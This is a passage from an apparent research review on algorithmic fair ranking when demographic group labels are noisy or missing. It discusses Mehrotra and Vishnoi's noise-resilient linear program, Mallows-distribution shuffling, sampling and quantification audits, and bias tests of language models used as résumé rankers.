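The cuts also leave gaps in the ranking. The rounding method keeps only a share $1-1/d$ of each placement's probability, so a position that was full in the linear program is empty with probability $1/d$. With $d=4$, a list of 100 would have 25 gaps on average. *On a generalization of iterated and randomized rounding* (2018) calls the output of this kind of rounding an "almost perfect matching", and Rohwedder and colleagues note that the approach cannot handle problems that require a complete one. A ranking must fill every position, so the algorithm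 needs another step to close the gaps, and the theorem does not cover that step. Closing them will often be easy. In the example, putting M1 in the empty fourth position gives an alternating list.

The experiments are also a weak test of the merging. According to the published pseudocode, the software cuts chains only if two rankings differ in more than 200 placements, but two lists of 25 can differ in at most 50. The software would therefore switch nearly a whole ranking at a time, which is almost the same as drawing one of the original rankings.

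The method of Rohwedder and colleagues fills every position and keeps total utility at least as high as in the fractional solution. But it controls errors only in sums that involve a single person or a single position, and a group's count in a prefix involves many positions. A designer might avoid this problem by assigning people to pages of ten instead of to positions, because a group's expected count on a page would then involve only one page. Another method would still have to set the order within each page.

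### Three experiments

Mehrotra and Vishnoi tested the algorithm by having it rank 25 items from pools of 500. They calculated utility with the usual logarithmic discount. They varied the limits from none to exactly equal representation and repeated each test 500 or 1,000 times.

They measured fairness by the gap between the largest and smallest groups in the top 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, using the true groups. The score is

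$$1-\frac1Z\sum_{k=5,10,\dots}\frac{1}{\log k}\,\big(\text{largest count}-\text{smallest count in the top }k\big),$$

where $Z$ makes the worst possible score 0 and the best 1. A score of 0.81 means that the gap averages about 19% of the prefix, or roughly five people in the top 25.

The experiments compared the algorithm with four others. Mehrotra and Celis's method uses the same probabilities to select a fair set and then sorts it by score. The other three assigned everyone to their most likely group and treated those labels as correct. They were LinkedIn's DetGreedy, Singh and Joachims's method, and a greedy algorithm by Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi.

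| Test | Noise-resilient program | Fair set, sorted by score | Algorithms that trust labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data, two groups | 0.81 | 0.79 | at most 0.68 |
| Image search, two groups | 0.81 | at most 0.70 | at most 0.77 |
| Chess players, four groups | 0.67 | at most 0.53 | about 0.61 |

An algorithm with the correct labels scored above 0.99 in all three tests. The noise-resilient program's lists had at most 2%, 10% and 4% less utility than that algorithm's, so uncertainty about the groups reduced fairness far more than utility.

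With the uneven errors of the simulated data, a list needs about 80% of its places to go to people labeled as minority for an even split on average. About 60% of those people and 10% of the others actually belong to the minority, and 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%. Because group membership is so uncertain for most people on such a list, chance alone would give it a score of about 0.81, so the program probably did about as well as any method could at this mix. For the 35% minority share that results from trusting the labels, the same calculation gives a score of 0.68.

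The sorted set did nearly as well because the simulated scores were unrelated to group membership. Sorting by such a score puts the set in random order, so every prefix is a random sample of a balanced set. If a coin toss decided the group at each place, the average score would be 0.79, the same as the method's.

Sorting reduces fairness much more when one group scores higher. A list with 13 members of A above 12 of B would score only 0.50 for fairness. This probably explains the sorted set's results in the other two tests. The image test used the same Google results and groups as the set-selection test and scored each image by its place in those results. In the chess test, ordering players by rating was less fair than any other method, so ratings must differ between the groups. The noise-resilient program has a limit at every position, so it cannot put one group at the bottom of the list.

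### Where the advantage grows and shrinks

Longer lists were fairer, as the theory predicts. When Mehrotra and Vishnoi increased the length from 10 to 30 positions, the program's best score rose from 0.76 to 0.85 on the simulated data, from 0.75 to 0.84 on the images and from 0.61 to 0.71 on the chess players. With 10 positions, DetGreedy did as well as the program on the images.

The program's advantage over algorithms that trust labels depends on how much label error rates differ between groups. On simulated data, when the share of wrong labels differed by 20 percentage points between labeled groups, the program scored 12% higher than two of the label-based methods. At 10 points the advantage was 4%, and at 5 points it disappeared. This fits the finding that equal error rates only weaken ordinary re-ranking, while unequal ones can make it harmful.

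Another test on the image data used correct labels flipped at random, as in randomized response. At flip rates of 10% or more, the program scored more than 6.8% better than any rival, and its utility was less than 3% below the fairest rival's. When no labels were flipped, it scored 3.3% lower than the label-based methods, probably because its limits in the experiments were not rounded up to whole people. With exact labels, unrounded limits force the program to split first place between the groups, and rounding the result introduces errors that an ordinary re-ranker avoids. The ordinary re-ranker is therefore the better choice for an employer with reliable labels.

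The program also handles overlapping groups, which DetGreedy and the greedy algorithm cannot. On the chess data, when Mehrotra and Vishnoi set limits for women, men, White players and non-White players instead of for the four combinations of gender and race, the program scored 0.64 and again did best. In simulations with four to ten groups, it beat the best rival or came within 1% of it.

### When the probabilities are wrong

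The theorems assume that the probabilities are correct, but in the tests on real data they were not. In the chess data, only 31% of the players with a probability above 0.75 of being a non-White man were labeled as one. Equal representation calls for about six non-White men in the top 25. The program would count eight players with probabilities just above 0.75 as about six non-White men, but on average only two or three of them would be.

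There are two likely causes. Mehrotra and Vishnoi did not calibrate the probabilities from the name-based tools. They also multiplied each player's probability of being non-White by the probability of being a woman or a man, which assumes that race and gender are unrelated among chess players.

They did calibrate the image probabilities but, as in the set-selection test, on all 96 occupations instead of the 41 with the most one-sided results. Among images given a 25% to 50% probability of showing a man, more than 75% did. If most pictures for an occupation show men, a face that the classifier finds ambiguous is probably a man's, and calibrating on the average over all occupations doesn't account for that.

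The program still outperformed the competing methods on both datasets, because they used the same faulty probabilities and most of them lost information by converting these to labels. But its results may not be good. It scored 0.67 on the chess measure, while a random draw from a pool with four equal groups would score about 0.73.

Miscalibration also makes the guarantee least accurate on long lists, where the theory makes it tightest. Suppose the software overestimates everyone's probability of belonging to B by five percentage points, and the true probability is near 0.5. The top 100 then has five fewer members of B than expected, which is about the normal variation from chance. In the top 10,000, the shortfall is 500, while chance accounts for only about 50. The tolerance allows for errors that grow with the square root of the prefix length, but a consistent bias produces a shortfall that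 grows in proportion to the length.

Group probabilities also need to be conditioned on the score when labels come from randomized response, even though the flip rate is public. Mehrotra and Vishnoi give everyone labeled B the same probability of belonging to group B, $(1-\eta)\,|G_B|/|N_B|$, where $\eta$ is the flip rate, $|G_B|$ is the size of group B and $|N_B|$ is the number of people labeled B. In the recruiter's pool, this probability is 90% at every score. But when group A dominates the top scorers, a B label near the top can be right only half the time.

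### When the errors are correlated

The other assumption is that one person's group membership reveals nothing about another's. It fails when an outdated census figure is used for a whole neighborhood, or when a photo classifier makes the same mistake on every picture taken in a certain kind of lighting.

Even a weak correlation has a large effect on long lists. If each person has a 0.5 probability of belonging to B and every pair of memberships has a correlation of $\rho$, the number from B in the top $k$ has a variance of

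$$\frac{k}{4}\big(1+(k-1)\rho\big).$$

| Top $k$ | Standard deviation of B's share, independent | With a correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 points | 15 points |
| 100 | 5 points | 12 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 11 points |

If memberships are independent, the uncertainty in B's share shrinks toward zero as the list grows. If they have a correlation of 0.05, it never falls below about 11 percentage points, so no list is long enough to guarantee that B's share is between 40% and 60%. The tolerance $\gamma_k$ would keep shrinking even with this correlation.

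A designer who knows the source of the correlation could limit how many people in each prefix come from the same neighborhood or share a surname. These limits are also weighted sums, so they fit into the linear program, but the theorem would have to be proved again for whatever correlation remains. Duppala and colleagues' approach to clustering requires only a cap on the number of wrong labels and does not assume independence. In a ranking, it would give no protection at the top, because if up to ten B labels may be wrong, they could be the first ten on the list.

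For errors that are not random and independent, Mehrotra and Vishnoi advise designers to test the method carefully on data from the application.

### Later work

As of December 2026, the noise-resilient program appears to have no published extension, independent test or reported use in a product. Later papers on fair ranking have mostly studied other approaches. *Predictive Uncertainty-based Bias Mitigation in Ranking* (2023) describes the program as a follow-up to the experiments of Ghosh and colleagues, but its own method uses uncertainty in the relevance scores to improve the trade-off between fairness and utility. *Fairness in Ranking: Robustness through Randomization without the Protected Attribute* (2024) considers noisy constraints, but compares its method with DetConstSort and two others, not with the program.

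Recent work on new kinds of fairness still assumes that the protected attribute is known. In *Fair Bubble Sort*, Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues (2026) deal with attributes such as age or income, which other methods have to cut into groups at arbitrary thresholds. They count the pairs of people in which the higher-ranked person has the larger value and the pairs in which that person has the smaller value, and they call a ranking perfectly fair if the two counts are equal. Their algorithm starts from the score order and swaps neighbors until the counts are close enough, and they prove that it uses the fewest swaps possible.

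A group probability is also a number on a continuous scale, so a designer could try using it as the attribute. The result would be a list in which people with a high probability of belonging to B rank neither higher nor lower overall than the rest. But the measure depends only on the order of the values, so the difference between probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 would count as much as the difference between 0.9 and 0.1. The measure also sets no limit on each group's share of any prefix, so a list with 25 members of B, then 50 of A, then 25 of B would count as perfectly fair.

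## Ranking and auditing without a label for each person

A platform with no group labels and no group probabilities it trusts can still randomize the order of its lists, or leave the order alone and measure how fair the lists are overall. Wang and colleagues distinguish this situation, in which the data are missing or off limits, from "fairness under unawareness", in which a designer deliberately keeps the protected attribute out of a model. Papers on ranking often use "unawareness" for missing data too.

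### Shuffling with the Mallows distribution

Colin Mallows proposed a distribution in 1957 that produces random orders resembling a given one. It measures the distance $d$ between two orders by counting the pairs of items that they put in opposite orders. The probability of drawing the order $\pi$ is

$$P(\pi)=\frac{e^{-\theta\, d(\pi,\pi_0)}}{Z},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting order and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If $\theta$ is 0, every order is equally likely. If $\theta$ is large, the draw nearly always returns the starting order.

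Suppose a list has two men with scores of 10 and 9 and a woman with a score of 8.

| Order | Pairs reversed | $\theta=0$ | $\theta=0.5$ | $\theta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M10, M9, W8 | 0 | 17% | 32% | 49% |
| M10, W8, M9 | 1 | 17% | 19% | 18% |
| M9, M10, W8 | 1 | 17% | 19% | 18% |
| M9, W8, M10 | 2 | 17% | 12% | 7% |
| W8, M10, M9 | 2 | 17% | 12% | 7% |
| W8, M9, M10 | 3 | 17% | 7% | 2% |

With $\theta=1$, the woman comes first 9% of the time instead of never, and the average utility falls by 1%, from 19.68 to 19.47. The software doesn't need her gender as an input.

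It also ignores how far apart the scores are, so she would have the same 9% chance if her score were 1 instead of 8. Singh, Kempe and Joachims instead propose randomization that depends on how likely each person is to deserve a place.

### An attribute the algorithm never saw

Kliachkin, Psaroudaki and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Ranking: Robustness through Randomization without the Protected Attribute*, randomly draw one or more rankings from a Mallows distribution around a starting ranking and keep the one that does best on a chosen measure. They measure utility by NDCG, which divides a ranking's discounted total score by that of the ranking ordered from highest to lowest score, so the maximum is 1.

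Their fairness measure adds the number of prefixes in which some group falls below its minimum to the number in which some group exceeds its maximum. They divide this total by the list's length, subtract that percentage from 100%, and call the result the percentage of fair positions. With two groups, a shortage of one is usually an excess of the other, so a bad prefix usually counts twice. For example, a list of five members of A followed by five of B has −40% fair positions.

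One test shuffled lists of ten people from two equal groups. Heavy shuffling made very unfair lists much fairer and nearly fair lists slightly less fair. A completely random order of five and five breaks the limits at about 2.5 of the ten prefixes on average. An alternating list breaks them at none and a list with all of A on top at seven, so shuffling moves both toward 2.5.

The test with a hidden attribute used German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 people, ranked by the size of their loan. The algorithms received each person's sex and whether they were under 35, which made four groups, but not whether the person owned a home (713 people), rented (179) or lived rent-free (108). Kliachkin and colleagues began with a ranking that was roughly fair to the four known groups and shuffled it with $\theta$ at 0.5 or 1. They compared the results with those of DetConstSort, ApproxMultiValuedIPF (a similar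 algorithm) and an exact optimization on lists of 10 to 100 people.

The three competing algorithms cannot guarantee anything about housing. Kliachkin and colleagues argue that shuffling is a reasonable compromise among all unrecorded attributes and makes the output more balanced on any of them. They also report that shuffling performed well against DetConstSort and the similar algorithm when they added random noise to the competing algorithms' limits. Longer shuffled lists had higher NDCG, and the best of 15 draws came close to the exact optimization.

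This is weak evidence about unseen groups. Housing is related to the known attributes (38% of the women under 35 rented, but only 9% of the men 35 and over), so balancing the known groups already affects the number of renters near the top. The experiment added noise to the limits, not the labels, so it doesn't test what happens when software gets people's groups wrong. And if the measure is utility, keeping the best of 15 draws favors orders close to the starting one, which undoes some of the shuffling.

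### When shuffling helps

Shuffling helps an unseen group most when its members sit just below people with nearly the same scores. In Singh and Joachims's example of three men and three women with nearly equal relevance, shuffling with $\theta=0.5$ leaves the women with 27% less exposure than the men, compared with 45% less without shuffling. Shuffling loses little utility here because even the worst order of these six people loses only 1.6%. The same shuffle would reduce the gap as much for any other attribute that split the list in this way.

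The effect weakens as the list gets longer. However long the list, people move on average at most about three places with $\theta=0.5$ and at most about 1.2 places with $\theta=1$. This probably helps explain why NDCG rose with length in the German data. To mix a list of 100 as thoroughly as a list of ten, a designer would have to make $\theta$ about ten times smaller.

### Why shuffling cannot undo a strong bias

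Suppose a biased score gives the recruiter a list of 50 members of A followed by 50 members of B. With $\theta=0.5$, the chance that anyone from B reaches the top 10 is about three in a billion.

Setting $\theta$ to 0 would raise B's expected share of the top 10 to 50%, but the scores would then have no influence, and any single list could still be lopsided by chance. If the bias had kept most of B off the list, shuffling the list would not bring them back. Shuffling the whole pool would give them a chance to appear, but the list's expected mix would then match the pool's, so a group that makes up a tenth of the applicants would get a tenth of the places on average, not half.

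Shuffling moves B up by the same amount whether its low scores reflect prejudice or a real difference in qualifications. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) points out that random noise weakens the link between a score and a group only by making the score less informative. The paper studies image classifiers that may decline to answer, and uses noise as a baseline: a scoring method is not worth using if some amount of random noise does at least as well on both fairness and accuracy, and better on one. The same test would suit fair ranking methods.

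Randomization can reduce utility even with labels. *Towards FairRAG* (2026) tested rankers that choose documents for a language model to use in its answers. One randomized ranker tracked women's share of exposure as it built the list and adjusted the odds to move that share toward 50%. Its utility was 78%, compared with 87% for the ordinary ranker and 88% for one that forced the balance directly. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) mentions as another drawback that the same person can get different decisions when the process runs again. In a ranking, an applicant could place third one day and eighth the next.

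### Labeling a sample

An auditor who only wants to know B's share of the top places can label some of the people and estimate the rest. Kırnap and colleagues assume that labels are available at a price, for example from paid annotators. They sample more heavily near the top of the list, where errors matter most, and correct for this with the Horvitz-Thompson estimator:

$$\text{estimated share of B in the top }k=\frac1k\sum_{i}\frac{1}{s_i}.$$

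The sum runs over the sampled members of B in the top $k$, and $s_i$ is the chance that person $i$ entered the sample.

Suppose an auditor labels everyone in the top 10 of a list of 100 and a random 18 of the other 90. She finds two members of B in the top 10 and nine among the 18. Each of the nine had a 20% chance of selection and so counts as five people. The estimate is therefore 2 + 45 = 47 members of B in the list, or 47%. The unweighted share among the labeled people is only 11 out of 28, or 39%, because the sample overrepresents the top 10, where members of B are rarer.

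Kırnap and colleagues simulated 800 search systems, each ranking 100 documents per query for 50 queries, and used only 10% of the labels. The typical error in a group's exposure was 0.034 with their method, 0.042 when they sampled every position equally, and 0.141 when they deleted the unlabeled documents and moved the others up. For measures that give every position in the top $k$ the same weight, equal sampling did about as well as their method.

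They call their estimates unbiased, which is true of shares and exposure but not of the absolute or squared gap between a share and its target. When the true gap is zero, sampling error can only make the estimate larger. If only ten randomly chosen people in a perfectly balanced list of 100 are labeled, the estimated share will be off by about 12 percentage points on average, and the list will look unfair.

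The method covers only two groups. An auditor can reuse a person's label in every search where that person appears, but new people need new labels.

### Correcting for known error rates

Guessed labels are cheaper, but they can hide unfairness completely. *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information* (Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a recruiting tool that ranks Bob, Charles, Alicia and Clair in that order, with both men above both women. If a program guesses that Charles is a woman and Clair is a man, the recorded order is man, woman, woman, man, which looks balanced.

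They prove that no formula can fix this without further assumptions. Suppose a program labels the top half of a ranking A and the bottom half B. If the labels are right, the ranking is as unfair as it could be. But if the program guesses A for anyone with a high score, whatever their group, the ranking may be perfectly fair, and the auditor would see the same data.

Two assumptions make a correction possible. Let $p$ be the share of A that the program labels B, and $q$ the share of B that it labels A. If people's guessed labels are unrelated to their scores once their true group is known, then

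$$\text{true shortfall of B}=\frac{\text{recorded shortfall}}{1-p-q}.$$

This is plausible when the program guesses from names and the ranker doesn't use them. The alternative assumption is that the true group is unrelated to the score once the guessed label is known, which could hold if group affects the score only through the guessed label. Then

$$\text{true shortfall of B}=\text{recorded shortfall}\times\big[P(B\mid \text{label }B)-P(B\mid\text{label }A)\big].$$

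One formula raises the recorded shortfall and the other lowers it. With equal groups, $p=0.1$, $q=0.3$ and a recorded shortfall of 6 percentage points, the true shortfall is 10 points under one assumption and 3.75 under the other. Unless the auditor knows how the ranker works, the correction could make the estimate worse.

Ghazimatin and colleagues tested the first formula by guessing authors' gender from first names and soccer players' nationality from last names. The corrected measures were much closer to the true values than the uncorrected ones. For the other formula, they built rankers that took the guessed label as an input, so that the assumption would hold. The correction usually helped there too, but it did poorly for one measure on a dataset of about 2,000 employees, and for one classifier on criminal records that appeared to break the assumption. Checking either assumption requires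 the true group, the guessed label and the score for the same people, which an auditor without labels does not have.

### Estimating shares directly

Quantification is a branch of machine learning that estimates how common each class is in a set of items, without trying to classify each item correctly. It is needed because counting a classifier's labels usually gives the wrong share for each class.

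Suppose a platform audits the top 10 of 100 searches, or 1,000 places, and members of B hold 200 of them. The classifier recognizes 80% of B and wrongly labels 10% of A as B. It therefore finds 160 members of B and adds 80 members of A, which makes 240 people, or 24%. The correction is

$$\text{estimated share}=\frac{\text{labeled share}-0.10}{0.80-0.10}=\frac{0.24-0.10}{0.70}=20\%.$$

| | True share of B | Share labeled B | Corrected share |
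|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 applicants | 50% | 45% | 50% |
| 1,000 places in the top 10s | 20% | 24% | 20% |

Counting labels overstates B's share where it is small and understates it where it is large, so B's shortfall looks like 21 points when it is really 30.

The correction needs the classifier's error rates for the people the search returns, which may differ from its rates for everyone. If a search for engineers returns 1,000 people, 200 of them in B, and the classifier recognizes only 60% of B and mislabels 10% of the others as B, it will produce 120 correct B labels and 80 false ones. The labeled share is then 20%. Correcting it with the rates for everyone gives an estimate of 14%. Correcting it with the engineers' own rates gives (0.20 − 0.10)/(0.60 − 0.10), which is the correct 20%.

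Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues (2025) build their method on this point in *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness*. They keep a separate pool of people or documents whose groups they know, run the same query on it, and estimate the correction from the results. In hiring, the pool could be users who volunteered their data.

The tests used 6.5 million English Wikipedia articles and 97 queries from a fair-ranking competition, covering three attributes: location, gender and the age of the topic. A classifier was trained on 500 articles per group, and the main test used a pool of 10,000 labeled articles for corrections. For each query, the tests compared the mix of groups in the top 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 articles with the mix among relevant articles, and measured how far the estimated unfairness was from the true figure. The best method, KDEy, finds the mix of groups that best fits the whole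 distribution of the classifier's probabilities.

| Average error in the fairness measure | Location | Gender | Age of topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDEy, corrected for each query | 0.132 | 0.037 | 0.129 |
| Counting the classifier's labels | 0.212 | 0.068 | 0.173 |
| Copying the mix found in the labeled pool | 0.188 | 0.305 | 0.213 |

When they reduced each attribute to two groups, KDEy's advantage over counting was not statistically significant. The corrections of Ghazimatin and colleagues did no better than counting on any of the three attributes. Those corrections divide the finished fairness score by a number below 1. Because the score here was built from absolute gaps, the division probably enlarged the effect of chance along with the real unfairness. Jaenich and colleagues correct the shares before computing the score, so their method works with other measures and with more than two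 groups.

Jaenich and colleagues took their labeled pool and test articles from the same collection, but limited the number of labeled articles per group to make the two differ. Volunteers on a hiring platform may differ from other users in other ways, and the researchers say they did not model such self-selection. They also give no uncertainty range for each estimate, which matters because the errors varied a lot between queries. For audits of classifiers, *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) shows how to get 95% confidence intervals from 1,000 labeled and 20,000 unlabeled cases.

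### What totals can and cannot do

In the example with 1,000 places, random labeling errors would typically put the corrected share off by about 1.5 percentage points, which is small enough to easily detect a shortfall of 30 points. In a single top 10 with two members of B, the typical error is 15 points, which is too large for the estimate to be of much use. An audit of totals can therefore show that a platform treats B unfairly over many searches without identifying any particular list as unfair.

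The audit also can't identify which people a re-ranker should move. In the example, 160 of the 240 people labeled B belong to B, but the audit doesn't show which ones. If the platform moves all 240 up anyway, people's positions will depend on their guessed labels and the correction will stop working, as it did for the earlier list that alternated between recorded groups. The auditor needs labels that the ranker has not used, such as answers that applicants gave only for the audit.

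The totals are still useful for choosing between rankers. A platform can run two versions on the same searches, estimate B's share under each, and keep the fairer one. It could also find the kind of vacancy with the largest gap and investigate the scoring there.

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, warns against reading too much into such comparisons. He used an audit to choose among five ways of training a classifier on US census data. Hiding some or all of the group labels from the training methods changed the choice in 37% of cases, but changing only the random seed, with all the labels present, changed it in 54%. The two figures are not quite comparable because the seed also changed which people were in the sample, and the audit always used the true labels to measure fairness. An auditor who compares two rankers should still run each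 of them twice to see how much the estimate varies between runs of the same ranker.

### Language models as rankers

Recent tests of language models that rank job applicants mostly avoid the label problem by inventing the applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 6,007 real US job postings and had models evaluate fictitious candidates whose names suggested a race and a gender. The labels are never wrong because the researchers assigned the names, but they describe names rather than people. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) acknowledges this limitation of its own 320 first names, which cover eight combinations of race and gender.

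A platform can't convert such results directly into effects on real groups. Suppose a model ranks applicants with distinctively B names five places lower, and 40% of the platform's B applicants have such names. The names then lower B applicants by an average of two places, and any other clue to group membership in the résumés could lower them further.

Even without names, other clues in a résumé can strongly affect how language models rank groups. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) used anonymized résumés that signaled ethnicity and gender only through sociocultural details. When models compared the candidates directly, Chinese men had an average rank of 1.32 among eight groups, and Indian candidates about 6.6. When models scored candidates and drew up shortlists, men ranked 0.79 to 1.15 places above women of the same ethnicity.

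The direction of the bias is also hard to predict. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) reviews studies that swap names on résumés and finds conflicting results. Some report a preference for White female names, others bias against men, and others less bias in recent models. It cites a study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias failed once the researchers added realistic context, and interview rates favored Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Fair and Reliable Organ Allocation* (2025), every model ranked Asian and female kidney patients higher when instructed not to consider medical viability. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* points out that accuracy measures won't reveal such patterns, since a ranker can score well overall while consistently demoting one version of the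 same candidate.

Tests on documents have real group labels. Samuel, Van Durme and Yang (*Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?*, 2026) compared six neural rerankers, three of which write out their reasoning first, on the same Wikipedia competition data that Jaenich and colleagues used, with groups taken from Wikipedia and Wikidata records. The fairness of the top 10 stayed between 0.33 and 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, while relevance ranged from 0.25 to a perfect 1. Samuel and colleagues conclude that reasoning neither improves nor harms fairness.

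The flat scores may be due more to the measure than to the rerankers. The measure combines eight attributes, and ten articles can't cover more than a few of the possible combinations. Even a ranking built from the correct relevance judgments scored only 0.35 overall, though it scored between 0.76 and 0.87 on each attribute separately. The separate scores are more informative. Every reranker scored lowest on the location of an article's subject, probably because the text often doesn't mention it, so the rerankers couldn't use a label that the auditors could look up.

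## Why ranking has received less attention

Researchers have published several ways to measure how fair a ranking is when group labels are wrong or missing, but only Mehrotra and Vishnoi appear to have an algorithm that builds a ranking from group probabilities and comes with a guarantee. Fair classification has many noise-tolerant methods, and the earliest is three years older than their algorithm.

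### How far behind ranking is

In 2019, Lamy and colleagues wrote that existing work on fair classification assumed a "perfectly reliable" record of each person's group. They credited Hashimoto and colleagues with progress in 2018, but only for particular measures of fairness. Esmaeili and colleagues addressed uncertain group membership in clustering in 2020. Mehrotra and Celis addressed it in set selection in 2021 and wrote that the effect of noise on fairness was still "largely unexamined".

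Also in 2021, Ghosh and colleagues knew of methods for handling noisy labels in classification and set selection, but of no work on how such labels affect fair ranking. When Mehrotra and Vishnoi published their remedy in 2022, they cited two earlier ranking papers on the subject, by Ghosh and colleagues and by Kırnap and colleagues, and noted that both only measured the problem. In 2024, Olulana and colleagues cited five papers on classification with unreliable or missing labels and two on re-ranking. They still called it an open question how different ways of training a fair ranker compare when group labels are guessed.

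In their 2025 survey of fairness with incomplete demographic data, Wang and colleagues list 31 methods, none of which ranks items. The closest is a method for survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as a death. It uses rankings only to check that similar people get similar predictions. Of the 31 methods, 25 change how a model trains and six change the training data. The survey has no category for methods that adjust a finished model's output, which is what a re-ranker does.

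This count exaggerates the gap. Wang and colleagues concentrate on missing labels, and their list also leaves out noise-tolerant classifiers such as the one by Lamy and colleagues. The citations in Mehrotra and Vishnoi's paper are a better guide for the period up to 2022. The paper cites nine works on fair algorithms for tasks other than ranking when group labels are inaccurate. Seven are about classification, although one of those deals with errors in the outcomes a classifier learns from, not in the group labels.

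### Clustering's lead is small

Of the nine works that Mehrotra and Vishnoi describe as covering "classification and clustering", only one, by Esmaeili and colleagues, is about clustering, and another, by Mehrotra and Celis, is about set selection. Clustering had an algorithm for uncertain group membership two years before ranking did.

Fair clustering with uncertain groups has since received a little more attention. Chhabra and colleagues proposed a defense against deliberate changes to group labels in 2023, and Duppala and colleagues published a method that handles a limited number of label errors in 2024. Ranking has more papers on uncertain groups than clustering if audits and experiments count, but fewer algorithms. Recent clustering papers also tend to assume that the groups are known. Uncertain groups have received unusual attention in classification, and ranking is only slightly behind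 the other tasks.

### Recent ranking papers still assume known groups

Six papers on fair ranking and top-$k$ selection from 2025 and 2026 treat group membership as known. Zhang and colleagues train their ranker on items from two known groups. *Fairness in Aggregation* starts with candidates already divided into groups, and Ferrara and colleagues need the correct age or income for each person.

*Ranking and Rank Aggregation with Matroid Prefix Constraints* (Ando and Yokoi, 2026) extends the usual limits to more complicated quotas, such as quotas for subgroups within groups. *An optimization-based approach to ranking aggregation with weak order outputs* (Aledo, Domínguez and colleagues, 2025) combines rankings into a list that allows ties, and limits each group's share after each block of tied items. The paper doesn't consider uncertain labels, but its format would suit them. If the first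 block holds 20 people, for example, the balance between groups is never checked on only one or two people whose labels are guesses.

Cai (2026), in *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection*, gives an example of what the assumption hides. A college weights grades and test scores equally and admits the top 500 applicants, of whom 150 are women and 30 are Black. The college wants to admit at least 200 women and 50 Black applicants. Cai's algorithm looks for a small change in the weights that meets both targets, such as 0.54 for grades and 0.46 for test scores.

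Now suppose the college has to guess applicants' race from their names. If the software recognizes all 30 Black applicants but wrongly labels 5% of the other 470 as Black, it will count about 53, and the college would conclude that its original weights already met the target for Black applicants. Cai handles tied scores carefully because the way a college breaks a tie can change how many members of a group get in. Label errors affect the same count, and here they change it by more than 20.

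Six papers are a small sample, and other recent work deals with unknown group membership. In 2025, Jaenich and colleagues estimated group shares in search results, and Behzad and colleagues audited LinkedIn with inferred labels. Both studies measure fairness in existing rankings but do not produce fairer ones.

### A harder mathematical problem

Mehrotra and Vishnoi explain the lack of earlier methods by saying that the other tasks are "fundamentally different" from ranking, so it was unclear how to adapt existing approaches. This is the only explanation any of these authors offers directly, and there is good evidence for it. Corrections for noisy labels in classification fail once software moves people according to their labels, and the rounding step in set selection fails when there is a limit at every position.

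One important idea, limiting expected counts, carried over from clustering and set selection to ranking. The differences between the tasks explain a delay of a year or two better than they explain why so little work has followed.

Research on fair ranking has similarly lagged on attributes such as age and income. Classification and regression already had methods for handling these as continuous numbers, but Ferrara and colleagues describe those methods as "inapplicable to the discrete, combinatorial nature of listwise ranking systems", and found almost nothing for rankings. So uncertain labels aren't the only case where methods are hard to transfer to ranking.

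Another likely reason, which none of these authors gives, is that researchers can prove much stronger theorems when groups are known. Ando and Yokoi prove that a simple greedy algorithm finds the ranking closest to a given one that meets limits at several prefixes. Their proof relies on the limits forming a matroid, a structure in which, if one allowed set is smaller than another, someone from the larger set can always join the smaller one without breaking the limits.

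Suppose the top two may include at most one member of B. If the groups are known, every allowed pair includes a member of A, who can be paired with anyone. A greedy algorithm, which picks the highest-scoring allowed applicant at each step, can therefore fill both places whenever an allowed pair exists. This can fail when only group probabilities are known. Suppose the limit is one expected member of B, and three applicants have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 of belonging to B. The two applicants at 0.5 are allowed together, but the one at 0.9 is allowed only alone. If she has the highest score, the greedy algorithm will choose her first and be unable to fill the second place.

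The main result of *Fairness in Aggregation* no longer holds, in the same way, when group membership is uncertain. The paper gets exact answers from a linear program because the constraints are totally unimodular, which requires every coefficient to be 0, 1 or −1. A group probability of 0.7 violates this requirement.

Dropping the assumption that groups are known therefore means replacing an exact algorithm with an approximate one, and Mehrotra and Vishnoi's guarantees are too weak to rule out any outcome for a list of 100. This may be the best explanation for why so little work has appeared since 2022. But clustering researchers faced a similar trade-off, and both Esmaeili's group and Duppala's accepted it.

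### Age and rival measures

The dates give little support to the explanation that fair ranking reached harder problems later because it is younger than fair classification. Calders and colleagues were training classifiers to satisfy demographic parity in 2009, while Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues' *FA\*IR* dates from 2017, but the first fair clustering algorithms also date from 2017.

| Task | Early method for group fairness | First method for uncertain group labels | Years between |
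|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 2009 | 2019 | 10 |
| Clustering | 2017 | 2020 | 3 |
| Ranking | 2017 | 2022 | 5 |

Fair ranking is a younger field than fair classification, which can explain why its first method for uncertain labels came later, but not why it still has only one. Ranking researchers produced that method in half the time classification researchers took to produce their first. Clustering researchers started at about the same time as ranking researchers and produced a method sooner. Fair ranking is now about as old as fair classification was in 2019, when work on noisy labels in classification grew rapidly.

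Fair ranking also has many competing measures. Ghosh and colleagues used several in their experiments because an earlier comparison had found that these measures often give conflicting results on whether the same list is fair. They had to exclude some early measures that can compare only two groups. Zhang and colleagues write that top-$k$ fairness has "no widely accepted definition".

None of them connects this to the shortage of work on noisy labels, but the connection is plausible. A correction for label errors usually fits only one kind of measure. Lamy and colleagues' simple rescaling, for example, works for a gap between two group averages but not for a limit on the number of people from one group in the top 10. With so many measures in use, each correction is useful to fewer researchers.

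Classification also has conflicting definitions of fairness, but Lamy and colleagues could handle demographic parity and equal opportunity with the same formula because both compare group averages. Mehrotra and Vishnoi went ahead despite the disagreement over measures. They wrote that they chose their main measure "arbitrarily", and they repeated the experiments with others.

### Labels at the moment of ranking

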